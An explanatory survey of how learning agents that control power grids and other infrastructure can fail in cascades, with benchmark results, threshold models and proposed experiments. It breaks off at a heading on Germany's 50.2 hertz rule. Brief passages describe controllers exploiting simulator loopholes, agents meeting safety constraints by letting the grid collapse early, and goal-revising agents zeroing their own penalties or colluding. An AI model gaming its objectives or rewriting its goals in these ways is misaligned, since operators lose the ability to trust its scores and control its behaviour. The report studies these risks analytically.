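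Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model on a map of Italy's power and communication networks, where the failure of one power station spreads to more than half the system. The map assumes that every server depends on the nearest power station. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) also analyses Italy's network and concludes that it is robust against total failure but has very vulnerable parts.

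A bigger objection is that the model includes the harm a communication network can do but not the good. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated Poland's 2,383-node grid using simplified circuit laws. A control centre received measurements over the communication network and sent back commands to cut supply or demand before overloads spread. The researchers removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link.

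Korkali and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, communication nodes had batteries and kept working through a power failure. In the second, a node's chance of failing was proportional to the local loss of power, so it was 50% where half the demand had been cut off. More links made the grid more robust in both designs. In the third, losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers attached to it, and more links made the grid less robust. They regard this last design as unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent it.

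The effect of coupling therefore depends on what happens when the link fails. The same should be true of learning agents that share information. Messages are mostly a benefit if an agent can fall back on a safe local rule when they stop arriving, but an agent that has learned to rely on them completely can make control errors when communication fails. Korkali and colleagues did not test learning agents, though. Their control centre also computed the best response from accurate data, so real control would probably contain cascades less well.

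### When agents spread the failure themselves

A power line in a cascade fails because its load exceeds its capacity, but learned policies can also fail one after another when nothing is overloaded. Each agent's observations partly reflect what the other agents are doing, and its policy is reliable only for observations similar to those in its training. If one agent starts to behave unusually, its neighbours may face conditions that were absent from their training, and their responses may then be unusual enough to cause the same problem for other agents.

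Suppose a sensor fault makes one traffic light release cars in a thin, steady stream. The agent at the next junction trained on traffic that arrived in bunches, and it learned to let side-road traffic through during the gaps. Without gaps, it may switch too often or hardly at all, which sends an unfamiliar pattern of traffic to the junction after that, even though only the first sensor is broken. On the motorway in Tennessee, where the agents decide in sequence, an odd choice at one gantry could in principle influence the next, although the fixed rules that correct the agents' outputs limit how far that could go.

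For the agents, the equivalent of margin is the range of conditions they trained on, which is harder to measure than a line's spare capacity.

### Tracing the first agent to fail

The first agent to show a problem may not be the one that caused it. A small deviation by one agent can have a large effect on a more sensitive neighbour, which then triggers the first alarm. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, February 2026) presents a two-stage method for finding the source of a failure.

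The first stage monitors each agent separately. It makes a tiny change, η, to the agent's observation, o, and calculates

error = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o) · η ]

J is low when the policy strongly favours the action it currently prefers. The part in square brackets is a straight-line prediction of J after the change, based on the slope ∇J(o). A large error means that a slight change in what the agent observes could abruptly change what it does. The method raises an alarm when the error goes well outside the agent's normal range.

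The second stage works backwards from the agent that triggered the alarm. It uses a critic, as in centralised training, to calculate how strongly each other agent was affecting that agent and whether larger deviations would have disproportionately large effects. It then moves to the agent with the strongest growing influence and repeats the search until it finds no stronger source.

Shefin and colleagues tested this in two games. In Simple Spread, three or five agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, three agents fight three computer-controlled opponents. The researchers made one agent act badly and checked whether the method identified it, over 500 episodes for each version of Simple Spread and 100 for StarCraft II. They trained the agents with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. HATRPO limits the size of each policy update, as PPO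 does.

| Game | Agents | Algorithm | First alarm correct | Correct after tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 3 | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread | 3 | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread | 5 | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread | 5 | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | 3 | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | 3 | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

These figures are high, but there were few agents to choose from, so a random guess would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth with five. When the first alarm came from an agent further down the chain, the second stage found the true source in 40% to 71% of cases, with the worst result in the larger group. In one five-agent episode, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 triggered the alarm at step 7. Tracing back from agent 1 correctly identified agent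 3 as the source.

The researchers also tested whether the method could identify the moments when a bad action does the most harm. They made the same agent act badly at a moment the method rated as sensitive and at one it rated as safe. In Simple Spread, the bad action at the sensitive moment led to longer instability in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figure was only 55% to 60%, where chance would give about 50%. The team's total reward was a poor guide in both games, so an operator who monitored only overall performance could miss a failure that was already spreading.

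The method assumes that each failure has a single source. It also needs a record of what every agent observed and did, which may not exist when the agents belong to competing companies. Investigators of real blackouts face a similar problem. Dobson and colleagues note that reconstructing the sequence of events can take months.

### Finding the agents that matter most

Operators also want to know in advance which agents most need backup or protection. Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impossible, because there are more than four billion ways to choose 8 agents out of 64. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead use records of normal operation to estimate the harm that failures would cause.

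Their method starts from each agent's expected reward when all is well and subtracts a penalty proportional to

ε + ξ + εξ

Here ε is how far the agent itself might depart from its normal policy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and ξ is the average of ε over the whole group. An agent that works perfectly has an ε of 0 but still loses some reward through ξ, because its teammates may be misbehaving. The method then picks the agents whose corruption would reduce the group's reward the most, either one at a time or with a reinforcement learning algorithm that plans the whole selection.

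Li and colleagues used three simulations: a battle with a team of 64 or 144 agents, a taxi service with 50 or 100, and a flocking model with 100 or 400 agents that follow fixed rules. In 17 of 18 tests, at least one version of their method found a more damaging set of agents to corrupt than any of five alternatives, including choosing at random and choosing the agents with the most connections. In the 144-agent battle, for example, the team's reward fell to 505 when the method chose 18 agents to corrupt, compared with 731 when the 18 were chosen at random. Predicted and actual harm had a correlation of 0.97 in the battle and 0.91 in the taxi service.

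An agent's position explained much of the difference. The most important agents in the battle were at the front, and the most important taxis were near the centre, where most passengers were. A single hostile taxi also harmed others by blocking their way there. An agent's number of connections was a poor guide to its importance, much as Hines and colleagues found that a map of the grid was a poor guide to individual blackouts.

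The study measures a worst case, in which the selected agents learn to do as much damage as they can, as they might if someone had tampered with them, while the rest follow fixed policies. An agent that simply stops working would normally do less harm, and different agents might matter most in that case.

### From games to infrastructure

Neither study includes a network whose parts can overload, protective equipment that disconnects them, or human operators. The taxi simulation comes closest to infrastructure, but a blocked taxi does not shift its load onto another taxi and make that one fail too. Li and colleagues leave real-world systems to future work. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well either method would work on a power grid, where several faults may occur at once and many agents may react to the same one. The finding that the first alarm can come from the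 wrong agent is more likely to apply to a grid, because it requires only that agents affect one another's observations.

The two kinds of cascade could also combine on a real grid. In the earlier example, three lines carry 180 megawatts, a safe total by the N-1 criterion. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 megawatts each and have 20 to spare between them. But the agents that control the flow may never have trained with a line missing. If they respond to the unfamiliar readings by sending just over 20 megawatts more, both remaining lines disconnect, even though the grid had enough margin to survive the original fault.

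## How well do multi-agent learners keep a simulated power grid running?

Simulated power grids are a more realistic test of learning agents than games, because their lines can overload. On a small grid, the best multi-agent method kept the power on for about four-fifths of each test period. On a larger grid, the same method doubled how long the grid kept running when it controlled generation, but failed almost immediately when it controlled switches.

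Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid. In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions in learned grid control, in which one agent had the task of controlling the whole grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys these competitions. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), partly written by RTE staff, presents the first benchmark that divides these tasks among several agents.

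### A grid divided into regions

The benchmark has grids with 14, 36 and 118 substations, the points where power lines meet generators and customers. Like grid operators, it splits each grid into regions with strong internal connections and few links to other regions. Each region has its own agent, with three agents on the smallest grid and eleven on the largest. An agent receives data about its own substations and partial data about the lines to neighbouring regions. The agents share one reward and act every five minutes.

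In the switching task, an agent can connect or disconnect a line, or rearrange a substation by moving equipment between its two busbars, the conductors that join equipment together. Splitting equipment across the busbars changes the routes that power can take and costs almost nothing. The task is difficult because there are so many choices. Seven pieces of equipment can be assigned to two busbars in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but half of these are mirror images of the other half. Of the remaining 64, one keeps everything on the same busbar, so there are 63 ways to split the substation. On the largest grid, one agent has more than 65,000 possible actions.

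In the generation task, regional agents turn down wind and solar output and charge or discharge batteries. A separate agent observes the whole grid and adjusts the other generators, so control is only partly decentralised.

At each step, the simulator applies the agents' actions and calculates the new power flows. On the larger grids, it also disconnects lines at random to imitate storms and other unexpected events. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps, or 15 minutes, disconnects automatically. The episode ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. Survival is the share of the full episode completed before it ends. A full episode lasts four weeks on the smallest grid and one week on the largest.

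### Test results

Marchesini and colleagues tested the trained controllers on two years of simulated data. The last column converts their scores into days.

| Task | Controller | Survival | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, 14 substations | MAPPO (three agents) | 0.79 | 22 of 28 days |
| | PPO (one agent that observes everything) | 0.38 | 11 days |
| | Doing nothing | 0.18 | 5 days |
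| | QPLEX (three agents) | 0.04 | 1 day |
| Generation, 118 substations | PPO (one agent that observes everything) | 0.67 | 4.7 of 7 days |
| | MAPPO (several agents) | 0.58 | 4.1 days |
| | Reconnecting lines only | 0.34 | 2.4 days |
| | Doing nothing | 0.29 | 2.0 days |
| | MASAC (several agents) | 0.25 | 1.8 days |

All three multi-agent methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. QPLEX estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the team. MASAC is the multi-agent version of SAC. Both did worse than doing nothing, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the number of agents.

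In the generation task, MAPPO outperformed the single agent after 3 million training steps, but the single agent overtook it after about 10 million. Dividing the grid therefore made learning faster but the final result slightly worse.

The successful switching agents kept more spare capacity on the lines than the unsuccessful ones. This is encouraging because agents can easily use up a grid's spare capacity, but the benchmark rewards them for keeping it. In the generation task, the reward is 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines. This average is a crude measure of safety because, on a grid with 186 lines, raising one line from 40% to 105% of its capacity lowers the reward by only 0.0035.

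The switching agents failed on the largest grid. Even in training, MAPPO seldom kept it running for more than a few steps. In the generation tests, doing nothing kept the same grid running for two days, so the switching agents probably did harm.

### Adding safety constraints

Some versions of the switching task include safety constraints. One constraint allows no unmet demand and no isolated parts of the grid. The other limits the total number of overloads and the disconnections they cause. The training algorithm penalises violations and keeps raising the penalty while they exceed a set limit.

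On the small grid, MAPPO's survival fell from 0.79 to 0.19 under the first constraint and to 0.04 under the second. The single agent's survival fell from 0.38 to 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. Under the first constraint, the agents tended to make one helpful change and then leave the grid alone, which worked about as well as doing nothing from the start.

One likely reason is that a collapse counts as a violation, and untrained agents cause collapses constantly, so the penalty can grow very large before they learn to avoid it. Another weakness is that the overload constraint adds up overloads over an episode, and a grid that collapses early has less time to accumulate them. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint by letting the grid collapse early. Similarly, a battery penalized only for damage does best by disconnecting.

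### Why switching failed on the larger grid

Marchesini and colleagues give four explanations, the first of which is the number of possible actions. Relieving a stressed grid may take several switches in the right order, and agents that explore at random almost never find such a sequence among tens of thousands of options.

Their second explanation is that changes that help one region often overload distant lines. Suppose two lines, two regions apart, each have a limit of 100 megawatts. The first carries 105 and the second carries 90. The first region's agent rearranges a substation, which cuts the flow on its own line to 90 but raises the flow on the distant line to 105. Every reading in the first region now looks normal. If the other agent does not react in time, its line disconnects and all 105 megawatts shift to other lines.

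The researchers did not observe this problem on the small grid, perhaps because each agent there deals with at least 40% of the lines (8 or 9 of 20). On the largest grid, each agent deals with between 5% and 18% of the lines, so it can't observe most of those it might overload.

The third explanation is that credit assignment is harder here, because the penalty for an overload may come long after the action that caused it. The fourth is that mistakes are hard to undo. Agents must wait before they can operate the same equipment again, and the episode ends as soon as a region is isolated. Random early actions therefore tend to destroy the grid before the agents learn anything.

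### Several agents, or a hard task?

Distant overloads and credit assignment are problems at least partly because control is divided among agents. A single agent would also struggle with the number of actions and the difficulty of undoing mistakes. Single-agent experiments help separate the effects of divided control from these other difficulties, because a single agent observes the whole grid and has no other agents to coordinate with.

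*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents on the same family of grids. On a 118-substation grid with random line failures, a PPO agent had a survival score of only 0.04, even though the researchers had narrowed its options to 50 promising actions. It scored 0.07 on a version with planned maintenance but no random failures. Plain PPO still did badly without too many actions, random failures or divided control, so these factors can't fully explain the poor results.

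Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, found the same weakness with the full list of more than 73,000 actions. On the large grid, a plain PPO agent lasted 113 steps on average, or about nine hours of a week-long episode. A second version, which predicted the overload each action would cause and considered only the 512 safest, lasted a day and a half. A specialised program based on a competition winner lasted two and a half days. These averages come from only five test weeks, but the differences are large.

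A central controller can keep the grid running through most test weeks without a learned decision rule. The controller reported in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) completed 189 of 208 test weeks on a 118-substation grid. It uses standard engineering calculations to propose combinations of switching, generation and storage, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the best. It took less than 0.77 seconds to decide in 99% of cases. None of the learned components the researchers added produced a detectable benefit. A policy that chose actions directly, without the simulated comparison, performed worse after training than before.

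Much of the failure on the large grid therefore comes from having a learner search for good switching sequences by trial and error. Dividing control among agents may make this even harder. RL2Grid describes its episodes as a month long, so even its plain agent's score of 0.04 corresponds to surviving about a day, whereas MAPPO's agents lasted only a few steps. But the two experiments used different actions and settings, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the number of agents.

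The same caution applies to the multi-agent success on the small grid. Marchesini and colleagues present the scores of 0.79 and 0.38 as evidence for decentralisation. But in *RL2Grid*, a single PPO agent with 50 preselected actions scored 0.74 on a 14-substation grid. Each of the three regional agents in MARL2Grid-TR has between 55 and 89 actions, so they may have done well mainly because each had a short list to learn. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) kept the algorithm and actions fixed on a 14-substation grid and found that changing how the grid was represented to the agent also affected both learning and robustness.

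One result suggests a difficulty specific to groups of agents. In RL2Grid, a single agent's survival rose from 0.74 to 0.99 when a rule prevented it from changing the grid unless a line was close to its limit. In MARL2Grid-TR, a similar rule cut survival on the small grid to about 0.20. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gave the agents too few opportunities to practise changes that require several regions to act together.

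Having the agents take turns may avoid this. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023) also activated their agents only when a line was heavily loaded, but used a fixed rule to decide the order in which they acted. PPO agents found the best policy whether they learned independently or shared information in training, as did a single agent. Independent agents using a version of SAC were unstable, and acting in a random order made learning less stable. The grid had only five substations and three agents, so the result may not carry over to a larger one. Other researchers have since proposed a central coordinator for regional agents, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026).

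### A gentler task

Multi-agent learners have done better on tasks where a mistake does not bring down the grid. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is a faster benchmark with five tasks, two of them for several agents. In one, five generating companies learned to bid well above their costs. In the other, twelve agents controlled four batteries, four solar installations and four flexible loads on a local network with 141 connection points.

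The twelve agents learned independently with PPO, although devices of the same type shared a policy. They cut energy losses by 3.8% compared with no control. Voltages stayed within the normal limits even without control, so the researchers also counted violations of tighter limits. The agents reduced these violations by 44%, from 8.7 to 4.9 half-hour steps a day, compared with a 32% reduction from a fixed rule that responds to local voltage. The agents trained alongside one another, unlike the batteries that Liu and colleagues trained separately.

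A version with explicit safety constraints again did worse, with only 9% fewer violations and no clear reduction in losses. But constraints are not always counterproductive. In another PowerZooJax task, a single agent decided which of 54 generators to run on a 118-substation grid:

| Controller | Daily cost | Steps with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 36% |
| Fixed rule: start the cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12% |
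| PPO with safety constraints | £3.50 million | 6% |
| Fixed rule: run every generator | £4.34 million | 3% |

The plain agent's reward counted only cost and did not penalize overloads. The constrained agent was much safer, but it cost more than twice as much and still overloaded lines regularly. When Pan and colleagues cut every line's capacity to 85%, overloads rose to 16% of steps for the constrained agent and 49% for the plain agent.

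### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates a new steady state every five minutes. Marchesini and colleagues note that it omits fast transients, the swings in voltage and frequency just after a disturbance. It also omits the detailed behaviour of protective equipment and of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. It can reproduce a cascade in which overloaded lines disconnect one after another. But if a dip in frequency made thousands of devices disconnect within seconds, the simulator would miss it, because the whole event would fit inside a single step. A good survival score is therefore no evidence that a group of agents would avoid such a shutdown.

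*RL2Grid* lists further differences between its simulated grids and real ones. The demand and generation data are synthetic, and real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points. The simulator disconnects some lines at random instead of applying the N-1 criterion. Real operators put preventing lines from overheating ahead of almost everything else, and they can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. PowerZooJax also relies on public or synthetic data, and Pan and colleagues warn that strong results on it do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

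A controller can also exploit a simulator's rules. In the competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, the simulator cancels an attack on a region if any line the attack could target there is already out of service. Their controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of three regions whenever loads allowed. Over 764 simulated weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of weeks completed from 679 to 706. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent a storm, and it would leave less margin. The researchers disclosed and measured this effect, but a learning agent could find a similar loophole without its designers noticing.

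### Average survival and rare blackouts

A survival score of 0.79 sounds respectable until it is converted into a blackout rate. If collapses happen at random at an average rate of λ per episode, average survival is

survival = (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

A score of 0.79 corresponds to a λ of about 0.49, or one collapse every eight weeks. Even the 0.99 scored by RL2Grid's best agent would mean a collapse roughly every four years. These rates are not forecasts for a real grid, because the simulated grids are under much more stress than a real one, which would not normally black out a country after five days without intervention.

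The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A score of 0.79 could mean that every episode fails after 22 days, or that 79% of episodes finish and the rest fail immediately. In PowerZooJax's generator task, the plain agent's worst days had overload costs more than ten times its average.

Survival also doesn't measure the size of a blackout. Isolating one small group of customers ends an episode just as a national blackout would. A controller could therefore improve its score by preventing many small failures without preventing large ones.

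Testing for rare events also takes far more data. After T years without a collapse, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/T a year. Two years without a collapse would therefore be compatible with a true rate of one every eight months. Showing that collapses happen less than once a decade would take about 30 simulated years without one. Computers can simulate that much, but the result would cover only the kinds of failure that the simulator includes.

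## Does a grid become less stable as more of its operators use AI?

In the grid benchmarks, every controller uses the same algorithm from the start. On a real grid, companies would adopt AI at different times, so operators with and without AI would share the network for years. In one simple model of this transition, a few AI-enabled operators improved the grid's performance, but a larger number made the grid unstable. However, the operators in that model do not learn from experience, and other researchers argue that learning would help a grid recover from a disruption.

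### RAND's model

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the model as a working paper in January 2025. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an earlier model with two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce. Load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much demand to serve. The grid's overall score is

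welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

The last term penalises any gap between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that gaps greatly reduce the score. Each operator's score is its own benefit or cost, minus the whole penalty. So if one operator changes its plan, its score and the grid's change by the same amount.

At each step, the model disconnects some operators from the communication network at random and selects one operator to revise its plan. A disconnected operator keeps its old plan. Any other operator chooses option a with probability

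Pr(a) = exp[T u(a)] / Σ exp[T u(b)]

Here u(a) is the score that option a would give if nobody else changed, the sum covers all the options b that the operator can consider, and T sets how strongly the operator favours better options. If T is 1 and three options score 0, −2 and −5, the operator picks them with probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Over 1,000 choices, it would pick the worst option about six times.

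Tapia and colleagues modelled four possible advantages of AI. In the main test, AI-enabled operators could consider every option, while the others could consider only options close to their current plan. In the other tests, AI-enabled operators revised their plans more often, were half as likely to lose their connection, or had a higher T. The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. In further tests, they gave AI to six operators of only one type.

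### Why a few helped and many did harm

The best possible welfare score was close to zero, and all the scores below are in the model's own units.

| Operators that can consider every option | What happened | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| One of each type | Slow, steady improvement | −15,000 |
| Three of each type | Fast improvement, fairly stable | −16,000 |
| Six or more of each type | Fast improvement, but more runs then fell into a poor state | −4,500,000 in the poor state |
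| None | Steady improvement to a middling level | −970,000 |

The boundary is uncertain because the paper once describes the second result as coming from six operators of each type.

An operator that can choose from every option can switch directly to a much better plan, which explains the faster improvement, but it can also make a large mistake. Suppose a generator suddenly cuts its output by 50 megawatts, and each of the other generators can change its output by only 5 megawatts per turn. They need ten turns to fill the gap. If the first generator had also been limited to 5-megawatt changes, it could have caused a gap of only 5 megawatts, which the others could fill in one turn. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the operators without AI acted as a buffer, and that the grid lost this buffer as AI spread.

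A wide range of options should also make large corrections possible, so the mistakes alone do not explain why runs stayed in the poor state. The paper gives three reasons. The next operator selected may be of the wrong type, since a generator can only partly correct an aggregator's mistake. The model's limits may rule out the necessary change, or the next operator may make another mistake.

The welfare formula suggests another reason. Suppose supply and demand are balanced but both are too low. One more megawatt would be worth 30 to an aggregator and cost a generator 20, and each megawatt of imbalance carries a penalty of 100. If both operators added a megawatt, welfare would rise by 10. But an aggregator that acted first would lose 70 and a generator would lose 120, so neither has an incentive to start. This fits the paper's suggestion that a central authority might restore the grid by changing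 several operators' plans at once.

RAND's later article about its energy research gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI-enabled operators' unexpected moves. But no operator in the model tries to interpret another's behaviour, and the paper credits the operators without AI with keeping the grid stable.

### How far to trust the result

Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the 2020 model by Wang and colleagues that they built on. Both versions had the poor state, but only RAND's had the good state, near zero. The researchers did not have the original code, and they suggest that different starting conditions, settings or methods could explain the discrepancy. If the good state is a product of their own implementation, the runs that "fell" from it were moving towards the only stable outcome in the original model.

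*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) makes the puzzle harder to explain. It analyses operators that take turns and use this choice rule to pick from all their options. In the long run, the share of time the group spends in any combination of plans is proportional to exp(T × welfare). With a high enough T, the group should therefore spend nearly all its time at the best combination, whichever state it passes through first.

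RAND's runs may have been too short to show this. The largest setting has at least 24 operators, so 1,000 steps gave each about 40 turns or fewer. Maddux and colleagues show that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of players. Alternatively, T may have been too low, in which case a huge number of mediocre combinations can together be more likely than the single best one. Raising T makes good choices more likely but can make a group slower to leave a poor state, because leaving may require someone to accept a temporary loss.

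Restricting the options need not change the long-run outcome either. In a related method, binary log-linear learning, an operator compares its current plan with one randomly chosen nearby alternative. According to *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014), this method still favours the best combination as long as operators can reach every option in small steps and reverse each step. Limits on options may therefore mainly affect how a grid behaves before it reaches that outcome, which still matters because it affects customers in the meantime.

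Only one of the four advantages, a wider range of options, produced the instability. Faster decisions, better connections and a higher T all led to a quick rise and then a stable level. But the operators in these tests had a narrow range of options, so the results do not show that the other advantages would be harmless when combined with a wide range. Combining wide options with a high T would represent good software most realistically, since such software should examine more possibilities and make fewer bad choices, but the paper reports the two separately.

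With only nearby options available, runs settled at about −970,000. That is far better than the poor state, but some 60 times further from zero than runs with one or three AI-enabled operators of each type. Tapia and colleagues think a somewhat wider limit might do better.

The model also provides little evidence about learning, because its operators choose by the same formula at step 1,000 as at step 1 and remember nothing except the current plans. "AI" here means a longer list of options, which an ordinary optimisation program could also provide. The researchers expect that other algorithms might behave differently. The model also cannot represent a cascade, because it contains no lines that can overload. A low score represents high costs or a mismatch between planned supply and demand.

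### Other models that vary the mix

A larger simulation also found a threshold, although it varied selfishness instead of AI. *Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025) simulated 1,000 households, each choosing among ten plans for its electricity use over 12 hours. Each household weighed its own comfort against how well total demand matched a target, and the households coordinated by passing totals up and down a tree-shaped network. The researchers varied the number of selfish households from one to 1,000 and the weight these households gave to comfort in 30 steps, running 100 simulations for each combination.

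The system coped with more than 90% of the combinations. Performance deteriorated seriously only when selfish households gave at least 90% of the weight to their own comfort. At that level, problems began once about 30% of households were selfish, and the researchers classify the results as collapse when more than 85% were. Their statistical method always sorts the results into low, moderate and high costs, and "collapse" is their name for the high-cost group, not a blackout. The households followed a fixed choice rule, so the study is not evidence about reinforcement learning, but its design could be reused to test learning agents.

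Johnson (2026) found in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that the effect of more capable agents depended on how scarce the resource was. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station. Each used a small language model to predict the next round's demand from recent rounds. An agent won a round if it used the resource when there was room or held back when there was not.

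When the resource could serve only one agent at a time, agents that used different models, adapted their behaviour and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. In the simplest version, which had no working language model, each agent used the resource with a fixed probability of one in seven, which implies an overload in about 26% of rounds. Once capacity exceeded about half the number of agents, the more elaborate versions did better than the simpler ones.

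Johnson set the simple agents' probability so that average demand matched capacity, so their success under scarcity is partly due to good central planning. The language models' weights never changed, and "reinforcement learning" in this study means adjusting a single number that sets how likely an agent is to follow its model's forecast. Even so, the same agents helped or harmed depending on how much capacity was available, which is a reason not to treat RAND's threshold as a fixed percentage of AI-enabled operators.

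### The case for decentralised learning

Ding and Pournaras reach a more optimistic conclusion in their July 2026 paper. If a central controller breaks down or an attacker takes it over, the whole system may fail. Agents trained on local and incomplete information can keep working when part of the network is lost. For example, if one junction's traffic controller fails, its neighbours can continue using their own sensors.

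They distinguish this robustness from resilience, which also requires a system to reorganise and recover after conditions have changed. On resilience, they compare MARL with federated learning, in which separate organisations train a shared model on their own data. Unlike in federated learning, one MARL agent's learning changes the data that others collect. When an accident blocks a junction, the agents nearby receive different traffic and can adjust to it and to one another. This coupling could make recovery possible, but it is also a source of instability because it can prevent independent learners from settling.

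Ding and Pournaras want agents to have workable credit assignment, communication that copes with limited bandwidth, delays and lost messages, and a safe way to fall back. When learning or communication becomes unreliable, an agent might make smaller policy updates, rely more on trusted local data or act cautiously until coordination returns.

They report no experiment, but other researchers' results support parts of the argument. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small grid with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators that a typhoon might cut off from the main grid. Its multi-agent method reduced load shedding by about 1.2 megawatts a day compared with a single learning agent, and by about 2.4 compared with a conventional optimisation method. The method was based on MADDPG,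 which trains agents with a central critic, so the result favours dividing control among several agents but does not test decentralised training.

Salazar-Peña and colleagues did include decentralised training in their simulated energy market. In the best decentralised version, the balance between supply and demand varied 31% less than in the version trained with a central critic. However, this result was obtained under ordinary conditions, and a different algorithm failed when its training was decentralised. Neither study shows how recovery changes as the proportion of learning agents rises.

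### Agents that revise their own goals

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in a position paper, *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, arguing that agents should be able to change their goals. They object that MARL and game theory usually assume fixed goals and interaction rules designed in advance, whereas infrastructure will contain agents from many companies, which nobody designed to work together. In one of their examples, a car's battery software limits charging to make the battery last, while the wall charger's software tries to charge quickly at a favourable price.

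Their proposal is for agents to develop shared norms through experience. A simple norm against hoarding would change agent i's goal from Jᵢ to

Jᵢ − αHᵢ

where Hᵢ measures how much the agent hoards and α is the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by keeping 10 kilowatt-hours to itself during a shortage. With α at 0.6 the penalty is 6, so sharing becomes the better choice. The agents would adjust such penalties over time, according to how their actions affect others and whether they meet one another's expectations.

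An agent that can change α has a reason to set it to zero. Li, Liu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. An agent needs a standard to judge whether a new goal is better than the old one, and if it can also change the standard, the judgement means little. They call for an "anchoring framework" that limits how far an agent's goals can change, but they do not specify one. They also accept that norms may never settle, and that agents which learn to cooperate may end up colluding.

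Learning norms by experience also involves making mistakes. In the driving example, a car learns how closely it can follow another by having a minor collision. A power company could not accept an equivalent mistake on a live grid, so most of this learning would have to happen in a simulator, where the agents might not encounter the unfamiliar agents that the proposal is meant to prepare them for.

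### An experiment that could separate them

All three papers accept that agents need limits of some kind. They disagree about whether more freedom to act and adapt helps or harms a grid after something has gone wrong. Tapia and colleagues found that freedom made mistakes larger, but their operators could not learn from the result. Ding and Pournaras expect learning to aid recovery, but have not measured whether it does. Both views could be right, because losing a controller is a different problem from having a working one make a bad choice.

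A useful experiment would simulate a grid with line limits and independently vary the proportion of operators that are learning agents, the range of options they can choose from, and whether they keep learning during the test. In every version, the researchers would disable a controller, interrupt communications and force one operator to make a single large mistake. The main measures would be unmet demand and recovery time.

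If RAND's explanation is right, the forced mistake should cause lasting harm more often as more operators have a wide range of options, even when they keep learning. If Ding and Pournaras are right, agents that keep learning should recover faster than identical agents with frozen policies, and they should keep this advantage as their number grows. To test the claim about single points of failure, the researchers also need to include a central controller and disable it in some runs.

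Agents that revise their own goals could form a further group. Li, Liu and colleagues would presumably expect these agents to do best when they come from different developers and have never trained together. Researchers would have to judge them by unmet demand rather than by their own rewards, since an agent that can change its goal can raise its reward without reducing unmet demand.

RAND's 50 runs per setting would be too few, because 50 runs could produce no lasting failures even if the true rate were about 6%.

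## Have interacting automatic controllers already caused large failures?

Yes, but the controllers in the well-documented cases followed fixed rules. No known published investigation has traced an infrastructure failure to interacting learning agents. Real outages are still informative because they show some of the simulated mechanisms at full scale, and investigators have reconstructed several of them almost to the second.

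These events follow three patterns, which can occur together. In a simultaneous disconnection, many controllers respond to the same signal at about the same time. In a conflict, controllers interfere with one another. In an ordinary cascade, the load from failed equipment shifts to other equipment, as in the example of the three power lines.

These patterns can all occur when nothing is broken. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) describes a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge in which every component followed its own rules. The backup systems did not engage, partly because the main power supply had not failed badly enough to trigger them.

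### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

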